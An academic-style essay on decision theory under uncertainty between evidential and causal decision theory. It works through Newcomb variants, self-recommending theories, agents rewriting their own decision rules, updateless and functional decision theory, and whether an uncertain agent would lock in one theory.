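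| Level | A, risk-neutral | A, risk-averse | B, risk-neutral | B, risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Second | 0.783 | 0.612 | 0.870 | 0.189 |
| Third | 0.746 | 0.744 | 0.722 | 0.679 |

Both rules favour A at the third level. They also favour A at every higher level, because each new score falls between the two scores it combines.

But convergence won't always favour hedging. Suppose the agent who is 20% confident in maximizing MEV and 80% confident in My Favourite Theory has the same credences at every level. My Favourite Theory always favours both boxes by $1,000. The weighted sum favours one box by $99,000 at the first level, $19,000 at the second and $3,000 at the third. At the fourth it favours both boxes by $200, and as the levels rise it approaches My Favourite Theory's verdict. Her low credence in hedging applies again at each level, so it eventually outweighs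 EDT's large stakes, even though her low credence in EDT alone did not.

An agent's credences may also fail to meet the conditions for convergence. Tarsney sees no reason why the agent should always reach a level at which the remaining rules agree, since one can construct conflicting rules at any level.

### A rule that applies whether or not she accepts it

Tarsney thinks the regress shows that at least one norm applies to agents regardless of what they believe about it. If every norm applied only to people who accepted it, someone with doubts at every level could never make a rational choice. He agrees with Weatherson on this, but thinks the norm is about rationality rather than which acts are right.

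His candidate is the enkratic principle, which says roughly that a rational agent acts on her own view of what she has most reason to do. If she is certain that she has most reason to choose some act, it is hard to see how choosing anything else could be a coherent response to her beliefs, even if she doubts the enkratic principle itself. If the principle is part of what it means to be rational, she can follow it without consulting any higher rule.

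A lot depends on how we state the principle for an uncertain agent. In one version, which Tarsney credits to the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood, she should maximize expected choiceworthiness, where an act's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it. A weaker version forbids only stochastically dominated acts. One act stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Tarsney's dissertation leaves open which version is right.

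The weaker version gives the expected verdicts in Almost Equal Amounts and Empty Box, but doesn't require hedging in the standard Newcomb problem. With a 10% credence in EDT and even odds on the million, taking one box amounts to a 10% chance of $1,000,000 and a 90% chance of $500,000. Taking both amounts to a 90% chance of $501,000 and a 10% chance of $1,000. Taking one box is more likely to be worth at least $1,000,000, but taking both is more likely to be worth at least $501,000. Neither act dominates, so the agent may choose either.

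The stronger version also has a problem when the agent is unsure between EDT and CDT. Calculating *expected* choiceworthiness requires probabilities, which could be conditional, as in EDT, or counterfactual, as in CDT. If the principle specified one kind, it would settle the dispute between the theories by stipulation, and the agent's uncertainty would no longer matter. To support MEV, the principle would have to treat EEV and CEV as two estimates of an act's worth and average them. That may be sensible, but it is much harder to defend as part of what "rational" means.

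The philosopher Andrew Sepielli has a more psychological answer, which Tarsney discusses. Sepielli isn't completely certain what the strings on a guitar are, but he can play an A7 chord without thinking about it. On a banjo he has to try. His uncertainty about the guitar is a disposition, while his uncertainty about the banjo involves a conscious feeling of having no direction. He thinks people can act on a rule once that feeling has gone, even if they still wouldn't bet their lives on the rule. He admits that this explains how people manage to act, not why acting is justified. But he thinks a leap of faith about a higher-level rule is less reckless than one about an ordinary moral rule.

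Sepielli has also suggested that fewer acts may remain in contention at each level. This could help someone with many options, but Newcomb's problem has only two, so removing one would require all the rules to agree.

### What a designer has to build in

A person can stop worrying about the regress and pick up a box, but a designed agent has to run some procedure, and the procedure at the top of its program will determine the choice without a further rule to check it. The designer could make the agent's credences in EDT and CDT editable, along with its credences in MEV and My Favourite Theory, but the agent would still need a fixed way of combining them.

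*The AI-design regress* (Robinson 2025) argues that AI designers face a regress similar to the one about moral uncertainty, and that existing strategies would have them stop at a point that is either too arbitrary or too difficult to implement. An arbitrary stopping point can change what an agent chooses. The agent with a 20% credence in maximizing MEV would take one box if its designer had it compute the weighted sum for three levels, but both boxes if its designer added a fourth.

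Some of the philosophical solutions are also harder to apply to a machine. Sepielli's relies on a feeling that comes and goes, so a designer would have to replace it with something like a confidence threshold and decide where to set it. Tarsney's suggestion for people with limited time is easier to adapt. Tarsney suggests that they stop deliberating when the drawbacks of more thought would outweigh the benefits, and a program could follow the same policy if it had some way to estimate both.

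If an agent can edit its own program, it can replace the top-level rule it starts with, but that rule will also determine whether it does.

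## What does each decision theory say about rewriting one's own decision rule?

Rewriting one's own decision rule is an act, so EDT and CDT can each evaluate it. Either theory might favour a rule other than itself, because people who can predict an agent's choices may treat her differently depending on her rule.

In 1982, Brian Skyrms asked which decision theory an agent should adopt for a whole series of decisions. A theory is self-recommending if it ranks itself among the best answers. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, restricts the test to agents who expect to update their beliefs properly, keep the same values and follow whatever theory they adopt. Otherwise a theory could advise against itself for irrelevant reasons. Suppose someone has seen a coin land heads but will forget this before she can bet on it. She would do better to adopt a rule of always betting on heads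 than to apply EDT after forgetting, but this is no criticism of EDT.

### Which theories recommend themselves?

In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) applies the test to an agent who doesn't know which decision she will face. In his main cases, she will choose between two options whose values depend on which of two states the world is in. Ordinary expected utility theory passes the test because, in each decision she might face, it picks an option with the highest expected value by her own credences, so no other rule can do better on average across all of them.

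Many of its rivals fail the test. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, a cautious agent can shrink the probability of doing better than some level from *p* to *p*², which gives bad outcomes more weight. Pettigrew calculates that such an agent would sometimes prefer to let a less cautious rule make her decisions, such as one with an exponent of 1.5 instead of 2. He also tests six rules for agents whose credences are ranges rather than exact numbers, and only one passes in general.

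Pettigrew calls a theory that fails this test self-undermining, and thinks it cannot be correct. Such a theory implies that using it is irrational, so if it were correct, it would be irrational to use a theory that is always right about rationality. Passing the test shows much less about whether a theory is correct. For example, maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, passes because every rule has the same worst case in Pettigrew's set-up.

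None of this settles the matter for EDT and CDT, because the version of expected utility theory that passes assumes that the state of the world is independent of the agent's choice. Pettigrew leaves the causal and evidential versions for future work. In a lecture handout, *Choosing from a point of view* (Pettigrew, 2025), he worries that every theory may be self-undermining without the independence assumption.

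His proof compares how different rules perform on the *same* decisions, so it doesn't carry over to Newcomb's problem. With a good predictor, an agent whose rule is to take one box will usually find the opaque box full, and an agent whose rule is to take both will usually find it empty.

His argument against self-undermining theories is also weaker here. Suppose a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to anyone who doesn't use the correct theory of rationality, whichever theory that is. The correct theory would then recommend adopting a different one, but it would still be correct. Causalists can say that Newcomb's predictor similarly rewards irrational people, so an agent may have good reason to become irrational before she meets him.

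### Before and after the prediction

Suppose a CDT agent learns that she will face Newcomb's problem next week, and that a perfect predictor will examine her tomorrow. If she makes herself a one-boxer today, the predictor will detect this and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. Because her rewrite causes the money to be there, CDT values rewriting at $1,000,000 and remaining a two-boxer at $1,000.

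The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that anyone who can commit to one-boxing at this stage should do so. He adds that the commitment turns their future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without making a decision. A causalist can therefore approve of the rewrite and still think that one-boxing is irrational for anyone who is free to choose.

If the predictor examined her yesterday, the rewrite comes too late to affect what he put in the box. As before, q is her credence that the million is there.

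| Examination | Theory | Value of a one-boxing rule | Value of a two-boxing rule | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow | CDT | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | One-boxing, by $999,000 |
| Tomorrow | EDT | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | One-boxing, by $999,000 |
| Yesterday | CDT | q × $1,000,000 | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | Two-boxing, by $1,000 |
| Yesterday | EDT | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | One-boxing, by $999,000 |

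The last row assumes that yesterday's predictor also foresaw any rewrite, so the rule she ends up with is evidence of what he predicted.

The agent may not know whether the predictor has examined her yet. Let h be her credence that it hasn't, and suppose that her new rule has to treat both possibilities alike. A one-boxing rule gains her $1,000,000 if the examination is still to come, and costs her the $1,000 in the transparent box either way. Even if she is convinced of CDT, she should therefore adopt the one-boxing rule when h × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, which means when h is above 0.1%.

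Timing matters in the same way when the other party is a copy instead of a predictor. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Someone who writes the program before it is copied should make it cooperate, because whatever she writes will go into both copies, and 2 is better than 1. Someone who can edit only one copy afterwards should make it defect, because if the other copy cooperates with probability x, defecting gets 2x + 1 on average and cooperating gets only 2x.

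### The successor a causalist would build

A CDT agent who could edit every detail of her decision rule would design a successor that takes one box only in Newcomb problems where the rewrite could still affect the prediction. The successor would take one box if the predictor examined her after the rewrite and both boxes if he examined her before it.

Suppose she rewrites herself on Monday. One predictor examined her on Sunday, another examines her on Tuesday, and on Friday each presents her with the usual two boxes. Her successor takes both of the Sunday predictor's boxes and only one of the Tuesday predictor's. If both predictors are perfect, she gets $1,000 from the first pair and $1,000,000 from the second, although the two problems look identical on Friday.

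Whether rewriting the rule can affect the prediction depends on when the predictor got his information. If the second predictor made his prediction on Tuesday using a brain scan from Sunday, Monday's rewrite could not have changed it, and the successor would take both of his boxes too. Meacham gives the extreme case of a predictor who made his prediction before the agent was born. Even a causalist who could bind herself to any plan would then take both boxes and get only $1,000. CDT does recommend itself in this case, which shows that a theory can recommend itself even when its followers get little money.

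The Smoking Lesion shows that the successor does not simply follow EDT in problems that begin after the rewrite. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) imagine offering a CDT agent two binding commitments: to take one box, starting before the predictor makes his prediction, and to give up smoking, starting before any cancer spreads. She would accept the first because it makes the million much more likely. She would refuse the second because she would lose the pleasure of smoking without improving her chance of survival. After the rewrite she would one-box and smoke, a combination that neither CDT nor EDT recommends.

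A causalist might also want to change how she uses chance. In a version of the Death in Damascus problem, Death comes tomorrow to whichever city he has predicted the agent will be in. Survival is worth $1,000,000 to her, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. For $1 she can buy a truly random coin, which Death can't predict, and use it to pick a city. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a CDT agent will refuse to buy it. She treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so one of the cities always seems to offer at least an even chance of survival without the coin. But if she could choose her rule before Death gathered his information, CDT would value a rule of buying the coin at about $499,500 and a rule of staying in Damascus at nothing.

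### What would EDT change in itself?

An EDT agent already takes one box in the standard Newcomb problem. She might still want to change how she responds to evidence, because learning something can lead her to a choice that she would have paid to avoid.

Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. Once an agent sees what is inside, EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes, whether or not the million is there. An accurate predictor foresees this and leaves the million out, so the agent gets $1,000. Before she looks, EDT would value a rule of taking one box *whatever she sees* at about $1 million. Meacham concludes that EDT is not self-recommending here unless the agent can bind herself in advance.

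He also discusses a case by Frank Arntzenius in which an EDT agent loses money by responding to evidence, even though no prediction influences the payoffs. The Yankees will play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. EDT recommends the Red Sox whichever she hears, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. An EDT agent therefore always backs the Red Sox and should expect to lose $7 over the series. A CDT agent ignores the announcements, backs the Yankees and should expect to win $7. Before the first announcement, EDT would recommend that the agent bind herself to back the Yankees in every game.

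EDT's advice changes in the same way in XOR Blackmail, the case of the homeowner and the termites. Before any letter arrives, EDT would favour a rule of refusing to pay, which saves her $990 on average. Once the letter has arrived, EDT recommends paying. CDT recommends refusing both before and after the letter arrives.

An evidentialist can escape these losses only if she rewrites her decision rule before the evidence arrives. Meacham considers an agent who has known from the beginning what both boxes contain. She never expects to get more by taking just one box, so EDT never recommends that she commit to doing so.

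Under both theories, therefore, the agent must adopt the new rule before she gets the evidence. Under CDT, she must also adopt it before the predictor gets the information he will use. A case called counterfactual mugging shows the difference. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, he pays her $100 only if he predicted that she would have paid him after heads. The table gives the value of a rule of paying relative to a rule of refusing.

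| When she chooses the rule | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before she sees the coin and before he examines her | +$45 | +$45 |
| Before she sees the coin but after he examines her | −$5 | +$45 |
| After she sees that it landed heads | −$10 | −$10 |

The $45 is half of $100 minus half of $10. In the second row, CDT counts only the 50% chance of losing $10, because she can no longer affect the prediction.

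### Functional and updateless decision theory

Some philosophers and AI researchers think that a good theory should not have deadlines. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and her predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly, they must give the same answer to 6288 + 1048. Similarly, a predictor with an accurate model of the agent in effect computes the same function she does.

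An FDT agent takes one box whether the predictor examined her on Sunday or will do so on Tuesday, and she cooperates with a copy of herself that already exists. She also smokes in the Smoking Lesion, because the lesion does not compute anything about her decision. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, she does not need to commit in advance, since she can act at any time as though she had already adopted the best rule.

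They make this claim only for "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends on what the agent does, not on the theory she uses to decide. If a mind reader were going to reward evidentialists tomorrow, an FDT agent would have as much reason as anyone to become one today. They think Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor rewards one-boxing whatever the reason for it, but they concede that nobody has a precise definition of fairness. If someone punishes everyone who acts the same way as a copy of one particular FDT agent, for instance, the punishment is for an action, but only that agent is sure to lose.

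FDT also requires an agent to imagine that a fixed function gives an answer it does not give, which is like imagining that 6288 + 1048 equals something other than 7336. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists this kind of reasoning among the major open problems in the field. FDT gives clear advice about exact copies and perfect predictors, but until someone solves this problem, its advice about agents that are merely similar is less clear.

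Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes EDT's deadline as well. A UDT agent does what she would have wanted to commit to before she received any evidence. She pays $10 in counterfactual mugging even after she sees the coin land heads, because a rule of paying was worth $45 before the toss. This is a stable way to choose, but she knowingly hands over money and gets nothing for it. Some will see that as a reason to reject UDT, just as others see CDT's need for commitments as a reason to reject CDT.

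### Can an agent trust its successors?

A designer who wants an AI system to stay safe needs to know whether it will keep the decision rule she gave it. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, say that a property of an agent "tiles" if the agent has no motive to change it over time. CDT does not tile in Newcomb's problem. They give what they describe as proof sketches that a version of UDT tiles under certain assumptions.

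The simplest proof concerns an agent who chooses a response to every possible observation at once. For any plan that includes rewriting herself, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without it. If outcomes depend only on behaviour, which is a version of the fairness assumption, the plan with rewriting can't be better than the one without. So the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite herself, though she may be indifferent.

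Demski and colleagues do not find this very satisfying, because no real agent could work out every response in advance, and because an agent who chooses everything in a single calculation never has to trust a later decision that she can't foresee. They therefore turn to an earlier version of UDT, which chooses one response at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must choose between a red and a green button twice. Her memory of the first choice is erased, and a note tells her when she is making the second. She gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If she expects to choose red on the other occasion, she will choose red on this one too. She would then do better with a rule that made both choices together.

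To prove that this agent won't want to rewrite herself, Demski and colleagues have to rule out such coordination failures. They also assume that each rewrite changes her response to only one observation, and that she can estimate how good her best later choice will be without knowing what it is. They compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding it. These assumptions are strong, and the result falls far short of showing that a real system would not rewrite itself.

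Earlier work tried to have an agent prove that its successor's actions would be good, but Löb's theorem was an obstacle. The theorem states that if a system can prove that a statement's provability implies its truth, it can also prove the statement. An agent that could certify in advance that everything a successor with the same axioms proves is true could therefore prove any statement, including false ones. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that this obstacle does not apply to probabilistic reasoning, which is why Demski and colleagues work with expected values.

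Their approach has its own problem, because UDT relies on the agent's earliest beliefs. A real agent that hasn't had time to think may start with almost arbitrary beliefs about the consequences of its choices, and following commitments based on them would be unwise. Demski and colleagues want the agent to act as though it had learned from later reasoning wherever that would help, but they have not yet found a way to formalize this.

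### Where the two theories still disagree

If no predictor has gathered information and no evidence has arrived, CDT and EDT largely agree about which rule to adopt for problems with predictors. Both favour taking one box, refusing to pay the blackmailer and paying in counterfactual mugging. They still disagree about predictions made too early for the rewrite to affect. Similarly, if an agent's willingness to give up smoking is evidence that she doesn't have the lesion, EDT may favour a rule against smoking while CDT does not.

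They also disagree about correlated agents whom the rewrite cannot influence. CDT takes into account any copies that an agent makes after rewriting herself, because they will inherit her new rule. If copies already exist on distant planets, EDT treats her adopting a rule as evidence that they are adopting it too, while CDT ignores that evidence. In Wilkinson's example of the risk-averse altruist, CDT would have her adopt a rule of making the certain rescue, and EDT would have her adopt a rule of taking the gamble, however early she chooses. The same is true of Oesterheld's proposal to cooperate with distant civilizations, since an agent's new rule can be evidence that they will cooperate but cannot cause them to.

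In Moral Newcomb, where the boxes hold doses of a cure, the distant agents affect the *size* of the disagreement between CDT and EDT. If the predictor has yet to examine the agent, both theories favour a one-boxing rule, and the other agents only strengthen EDT's case for it. If he has already examined her, CDT favours a two-boxing rule by one life. EDT favours a one-boxing rule by 8.8 lives if she is alone, and by tens of thousands if a million others are even weakly correlated with her. An agent unsure which theory is right would have to weigh those lives against the one life that, according to CDT, she would give up by adopting a one-boxing rule.

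## Would an uncertain agent lock in the theory with the higher stakes?

For an agent who maximizes MEV and expects a million weakly correlated agents in Moral Newcomb, even a 1% credence in EDT makes a one-boxing rule look much better than a two-boxing rule. But she could keep her current rule and weigh the theories again in each new problem, so this doesn't by itself show that she should write EDT into herself permanently.

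MacAskill and colleagues do not discuss self-modification in the Wager. The comparisons below extend their formula and published work on the value of information, and those philosophers have not defended the conclusions.

### Keeping the rule or replacing it

Suppose an agent with a 10% credence in EDT expects to meet ten perfect predictors, all of whom have already examined her. One offers her a transparent box that holds $1 and an opaque box that holds either $1,001 or nothing. The other nine each offer a transparent box that holds $10 and an opaque box that holds either $11 or nothing. In the first problem, the stakes are $1,000 for EDT and $1 for CDT. In each of the others, they are $1 for EDT and $10 for CDT.

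We can credit a rule with 10% of EDT's stakes whenever it follows EDT, and with 90% of CDT's stakes whenever it follows CDT.

| Rule | Large problem | Each of the nine small problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep maximizing MEV | $100 (follows EDT) | $9 (follows CDT) | $181 |
| Follow EDT for good | $100 | $0.10 | $100.90 |
| Follow CDT for good | $0.90 | $9 | $81.90 |

By her own reckoning, keeping the rule is worth $80.10 more than locking in EDT and $99.10 more than locking in CDT.

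The particular numbers don't matter, because in each problem an agent following the MEV rule gets whichever weighted stakes are larger, while an agent following a pure theory gets that theory's stakes even when they are smaller. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow explain a similar proof with a comparison to taxes. A government that picks the best tax regime for each state can't do worse than one that imposes a single regime on the whole country. Here the problems are like the states, and following a pure theory is like imposing one regime on all of them.

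Keeping the rule has a further advantage when there are more than two acts. In the Four-Box Predictor, an agent evenly split between the theories takes boxes A, C and D, a combination that neither theory recommends. If she had locked in either theory, she would have expected to save about half a million fewer lives.

So an agent who maximizes MEV has no motive to replace her rule with EDT or CDT, as long as her credences and common scale stay the same and rewriting herself doesn't change what is at stake later. In Demski and colleagues' terms, the rule tiles under these conditions. Lock-in can become attractive if one of the conditions fails, if she can't keep the rule, or if keeping it has a downside.

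### If she has to pick one theory

Suppose a retiring philanthropist must leave her foundation to either a committed evidentialist or a committed causalist, because nobody who would weigh both theories is available. If the foundation will face the ten problems above, she should value the evidentialist at $100.90 and the causalist at $81.90. She would therefore appoint the evidentialist, although she is 90% sure that he is wrong about decision theory.

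The threshold formula still applies if we add up the stakes across all the problems. EDT's stakes total $1,009 and CDT's total $91, so r is about 11 and the threshold credence is about 8.3%. The one large problem outweighs the nine small ones. In each small problem, the evidentialist will do what she thinks is worse, at a cost of $8.90.

The same reasoning can favour CDT. Suppose she expects only the nine small problems and is 90% confident in EDT. Appointing the evidentialist is worth $8.10 (90% of $9) and appointing the causalist is worth $9 (10% of $90), so she should appoint the causalist. If MacAskill and colleagues are right about correlated agents, an altruist will rarely be in this position. The risk is greater for agents who care little about distant strangers, because nothing enlarges EDT's stakes for them.

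An agent who can edit her own code is less likely to face such a narrow choice, because anyone who can install both formulas can also install their weighted sum. Even a cruder rule might be enough. In the ten problems, an agent with a 10% credence in EDT would make the same choices as the MEV rule if she took only the opaque box whenever it might hold more than ten times as much as the transparent one. Lock-in can happen this way only if someone or something else limits her options.

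### A part of the rule that never gets used

Suppose instead that EDT's weighted stakes are larger in every disagreement the agent foresees. An altruist with a 10% credence in EDT who expects a million weakly correlated agents in every problem is in this position, because her credence only needs to exceed about 0.001%. Maximizing MEV and following EDT then lead to the same acts, so both rules are worth the same to her. Any benefit from using a simpler rule is enough to favour keeping only EDT. It might save her time or memory, or make her easier for others to predict.

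Pettigrew considers a related objection to his test for decision theories, that a correct theory might be too complicated for a real agent to use. He sets this aside by assuming that anyone who adopts a theory will choose an option it permits. That assumption is reasonable for an ideal agent, but an agent deciding what to cut from its own program can't ignore how much calculation a theory requires.

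If the agent deleted CDT, she would lose the ability to handle cases she did not foresee. In Evil Twin, for example, CDT's stakes are $10,000 and EDT's are $4,800. With a 10% credence in EDT, she values following CDT at $9,000 and following EDT at $480, so having deleted CDT would leave her $8,520 worse off by her present reckoning. If the simpler rule saves her $1, she should adopt it only if her chance of ever meeting such a case is below 1 in 8,520.

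Ties also matter. In Almost Equal Amounts, EDT is indifferent between taking one box and taking both, while CDT favours taking both by $980,000. An agent following the MEV rule would take both, but an agent left with EDT alone might do either. Exact ties are rare, though, and a designer could handle them by keeping CDT as a tie-breaker.

An agent who takes these possibilities seriously would probably keep the rule unless the saving was large. Still, this seems the easiest way for lock-in to happen by accident. The agent could lock in EDT without being persuaded that it is true, just by simplifying its program and judging the unused part by the cases it has met so far.

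### What is it worth to learn which theory is correct?

So far the agent's credences have stayed the same. If they might change, an agent that locks in a theory also can't act on whatever it later learns about decision theory. An example from MacAskill and colleagues helps to show how much that information could be worth. Just before an agent chooses in Moral Newcomb, a time machine delivers a book from the year 10,000. By then people have discovered the correct decision theory, with arguments so clear that everyone accepts them, and the book applies the theory to her exact problem. The book costs $5, and she will forget what it says as soon as she has chosen, so she can't profit from it in any other way.

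According to EDT, buying the book and then taking one box is $5 worse than taking one box immediately. According to CDT, buying it and then taking both boxes is $5 worse than taking both immediately. So neither theory recommends buying the book, yet refusing seems reckless when lives are at stake.

The MEV formula implies a value for the book. Without it, she can collect only the larger of the two weighted stakes. With it, she will follow whichever theory is correct, so she collects both. Leaving aside the $5,

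value of the book = the smaller of p × (EDT's stakes) and (1 − p) × (CDT's stakes)

Suppose her credence in EDT is 10%. If hers is the only choice that matters, the weighted stakes are 0.88 lives for EDT and 0.9 for CDT, and the book is worth 0.88 lives. With 9,900 other agents, each one percentage point more likely to take one box if she does, EDT's stakes rise to 880 lives and its weighted stakes to 88. CDT's weighted stakes remain 0.9, and the book is now worth 0.9 lives. Adding more correlated agents won't increase the book's value, because she would already take one box without it. It can help her only by showing that she should take both, which would save one more life.

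Even so, 0.9 lives is well worth $5. If she expects to face 1,000 such problems and could remember what she read, the book would be worth 900 lives. She would also lose nothing by waiting for it, because she would take one box in the meantime anyway. If she locked in EDT before the book arrived, she would give up those lives for no benefit.

Real evidence about decision theory is much weaker than this book. In *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, Harris (2021) asks how valuable it is to learn how to make decisions, partly because society pays people to study the question. He imagines Artemis, who is evenly split between two decision theories and can take a university class that will leave them 90% confident in one or the other. Harris is discussing theories of risk and sets aside the dispute between EDT and CDT, but we can apply his example to that dispute.

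Suppose Artemis will face Moral Newcomb with no correlated agents. Before the class, they would take one box. There is an even chance that the class will leave them with a 10% credence in EDT. They would then take both boxes, because CDT's weighted stakes of 0.9 lives are slightly larger than EDT's 0.88. The class is therefore worth half of the 0.02 difference, or 0.01 lives, while the book would be worth half a life. If Artemis had just one exact copy elsewhere, EDT's stakes would double and they would take one box whatever they learned in the class, so the class would be worth nothing. The book would still be worth half a life.

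Harris also points out that learning the correct decision theory can be worthless, or even unwelcome, if it only shows an agent that all her options are worse than she thought. This shouldn't deter an agent who maximizes MEV, because her expected values already include the possibility of such bad news, and the chance of equivalent good news balances it.

### When free information does harm

In 1967 I. J. Good proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent who maximizes expected utility should accept information when she gives up nothing to get it. These assumptions can fail, and an agent who expects them to fail may have a reason to commit herself in advance.

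Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates the theorem with a race between two horses, A and B. A bet on either wins $1 or loses $2. The horses are equally likely to win, so it is best not to bet. But A has a 75% chance of winning if it rains, and B has a 75% chance if it is sunny. Someone who hears an accurate forecast can bet on the likelier winner and expect to gain 25 cents.

Neth objects that Good assumed the agent is *certain* she will update her beliefs correctly. Suppose she might misread the forecast and back the wrong horse, which would lose her $1.25 on average. If the chance of this is more than one in six, she should refuse to hear the forecast. Neth argues that some doubt of this kind is reasonable even for a person who in fact always updates correctly, since she shouldn't be certain, for instance, that she won't have a stroke.

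Ahmed and Salow describe an agent who should refuse to look at a clock even though she knows she will update correctly on what she sees. The clock has one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings. If the hand is at 53, she can learn from a glance only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three are even, so she becomes about 67% confident that the number is even when it is odd. Similarly, if the number is even, she becomes about 67% confident that it is odd. If she can bet on odd or even, and each bet costs 60 cents and returns $1 if it wins, looking will lead her to buy the losing bet every time. The example depends on a disputed view of perception, on which people can have evidence without knowing exactly what it is. That view may also fit philosophical arguments, since people are often moved by an argument without being able to tell how much support it gives.

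Ahmed and Salow conclude that the better advice is to make one's act depend on the answer to a question, and to look for the answer only when looking would make the act depend on it. By that standard, an agent should keep thinking about EDT and CDT if her later choices will then depend on which is correct. It is less clear that she should if those choices will instead depend on who argued with her last.

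#### Paying not to look in the box

Free information can also harm an agent who follows EDT when her choice is evidence about the facts she would learn. In Optional Newcomb, from Isaacs and Levinstein, the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. A reliable predictor has already predicted whether she will pay and how many boxes she will take. If she saw the contents, EDT would tell her to take both boxes, so she expects to find the million only if she stays ignorant, and EDT recommends paying the dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein note that she would rather commit her later self to taking one box, but she can't.

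An agent who maximizes MEV would pay too. Suppose the predictor is perfect and her credence in EDT is 10%. According to EDT, staying ignorant gains her $998,999. According to CDT, it costs her $1,001, which is the dollar she pays plus the $1,000 she will leave behind when she takes one box. Weighted by her credence in each theory, the gain is about $99,900 and the cost is about $901.

An agent that follows the MEV rule can therefore distrust its own later use of the rule, even if it will reason perfectly. But this is no reason to lock in EDT, because an evidentialist who saw inside the box would also take both boxes.

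Learning which *theory* is correct is different from learning what is in a box. If EDT is correct, an accurate book will confirm it, and the agent will take one box as before. The book can cost her a full box according to EDT only if it might be wrong or she might misunderstand it. (If the predictor has yet to examine her, CDT also favours a one-boxing rule, so a book that turned her into a two-boxer could do harm even if CDT were correct.)

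### Distrust of one's later conclusions

Suppose the agent expects to think about EDT and CDT for some years before she faces Moral Newcomb. Let d be the chance that she will conclude that CDT is correct if it is, and let e be the chance that she will conclude this if EDT is correct. Suppose also that if she concludes that CDT is correct, she will stop hedging and take both boxes, and that otherwise she will take one.

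Locking in EDT today prevents both changes of mind. If EDT is correct, this saves her from the mistaken one, and if CDT is correct, it stops her from making the right one. Lock-in therefore pays when

e × p × (EDT's stakes) > d × (1 − p) × (CDT's stakes)

Suppose an agent has a 10% credence in EDT and faces stakes of 880 lives and one life, with a 90% chance of rightly concluding in favour of CDT and a 5% chance of wrongly doing so.

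| | EDT is correct | CDT is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Her present credence | 10% | 90% |
| Chance that she will conclude in favour of CDT | 5% | 90% |
| Effect of lock-in if she would have done so | Saves 880 lives | Loses 1 life |
| Weighted effect | +4.4 lives | −0.81 lives |

Locking in EDT gains 3.59 lives on balance. The agent should therefore prevent her later thinking from changing what she does, even though she thinks that EDT is probably false and that this thinking will probably lead her to the truth. A correct change of mind would save one life, while a mistaken one would lose 880.

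The result would be the same if her later self followed My Favourite Theory. If she did not conclude in favour of CDT, her credence in EDT would rise to about 51%, so EDT would then be her favourite.

But suppose she will update correctly and go on maximizing MEV. She knows that she would reach a conclusion in favour of CDT 5% of the time even if EDT were correct, so such a conclusion should lower her credence in EDT only from 10% to about 0.6%. With a stakes ratio of 880, that is above her threshold of about 0.11% for taking one box, so she will still do so and lock-in gains her nothing.

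A conclusion in favour of CDT should change a hedging agent's choice only if e is below about 0.9%, the same threshold below which lock-in stops being worthwhile. So in this example, lock-in is useful only against a later self who would rely on her conclusion more than the agent now thinks she should.

She might still have that worry if she expects to keep maximizing MEV, since she could put far too much weight on a bad argument. Suppose she might come across either of two kinds of argument for CDT. One has the error rates above, but she would treat it as conclusive. The other would mislead her only 0.1% of the time if EDT were correct, and she would weigh it properly. Remaining open to the good kind gains about 0.72 lives, while remaining open to the bad kind loses 3.59. Locking in EDT is therefore better if she is more than about a fifth as likely to meet the bad kind as the good kind.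 That ratio is not far-fetched, since many philosophical arguments have convinced clever people and turned out to be wrong.

However, she has to decide this with her *present* judgement, which may be no better than her later judgement. The answer also depends heavily on her estimate of the stakes. If there are really 100 weakly correlated agents instead of 9,900, EDT's stakes are 17.6 lives. Lock-in would then save only 0.09 lives in expectation by preventing mistaken changes of mind, and would still lose 0.81. An agent who doubts her thinking about decision theory should presumably also doubt her guesses about how many distant agents resemble her.

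The same argument can favour locking in CDT when its stakes are much larger. In High-Stakes Predictor II, a million lives are at stake according to CDT and a stick of gum according to EDT. An agent who is 90% confident in EDT would have reason to lock in CDT for that problem if there were the slightest chance that she would later wrongly settle on EDT and stop hedging.

### Other agents who face the same rewrite

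If similar agents elsewhere are also deciding whether to rewrite themselves, her choice is evidence about theirs, according to EDT. This needn't favour lock-in. If a rewrite is evidence about the same agents as her later acts, and to the same degree, then counting those agents makes EDT's stakes as large when she acts as when she chooses her rule. The MEV rule will follow EDT wherever those stakes are high enough, so keeping it still can't be worse than adopting either theory.

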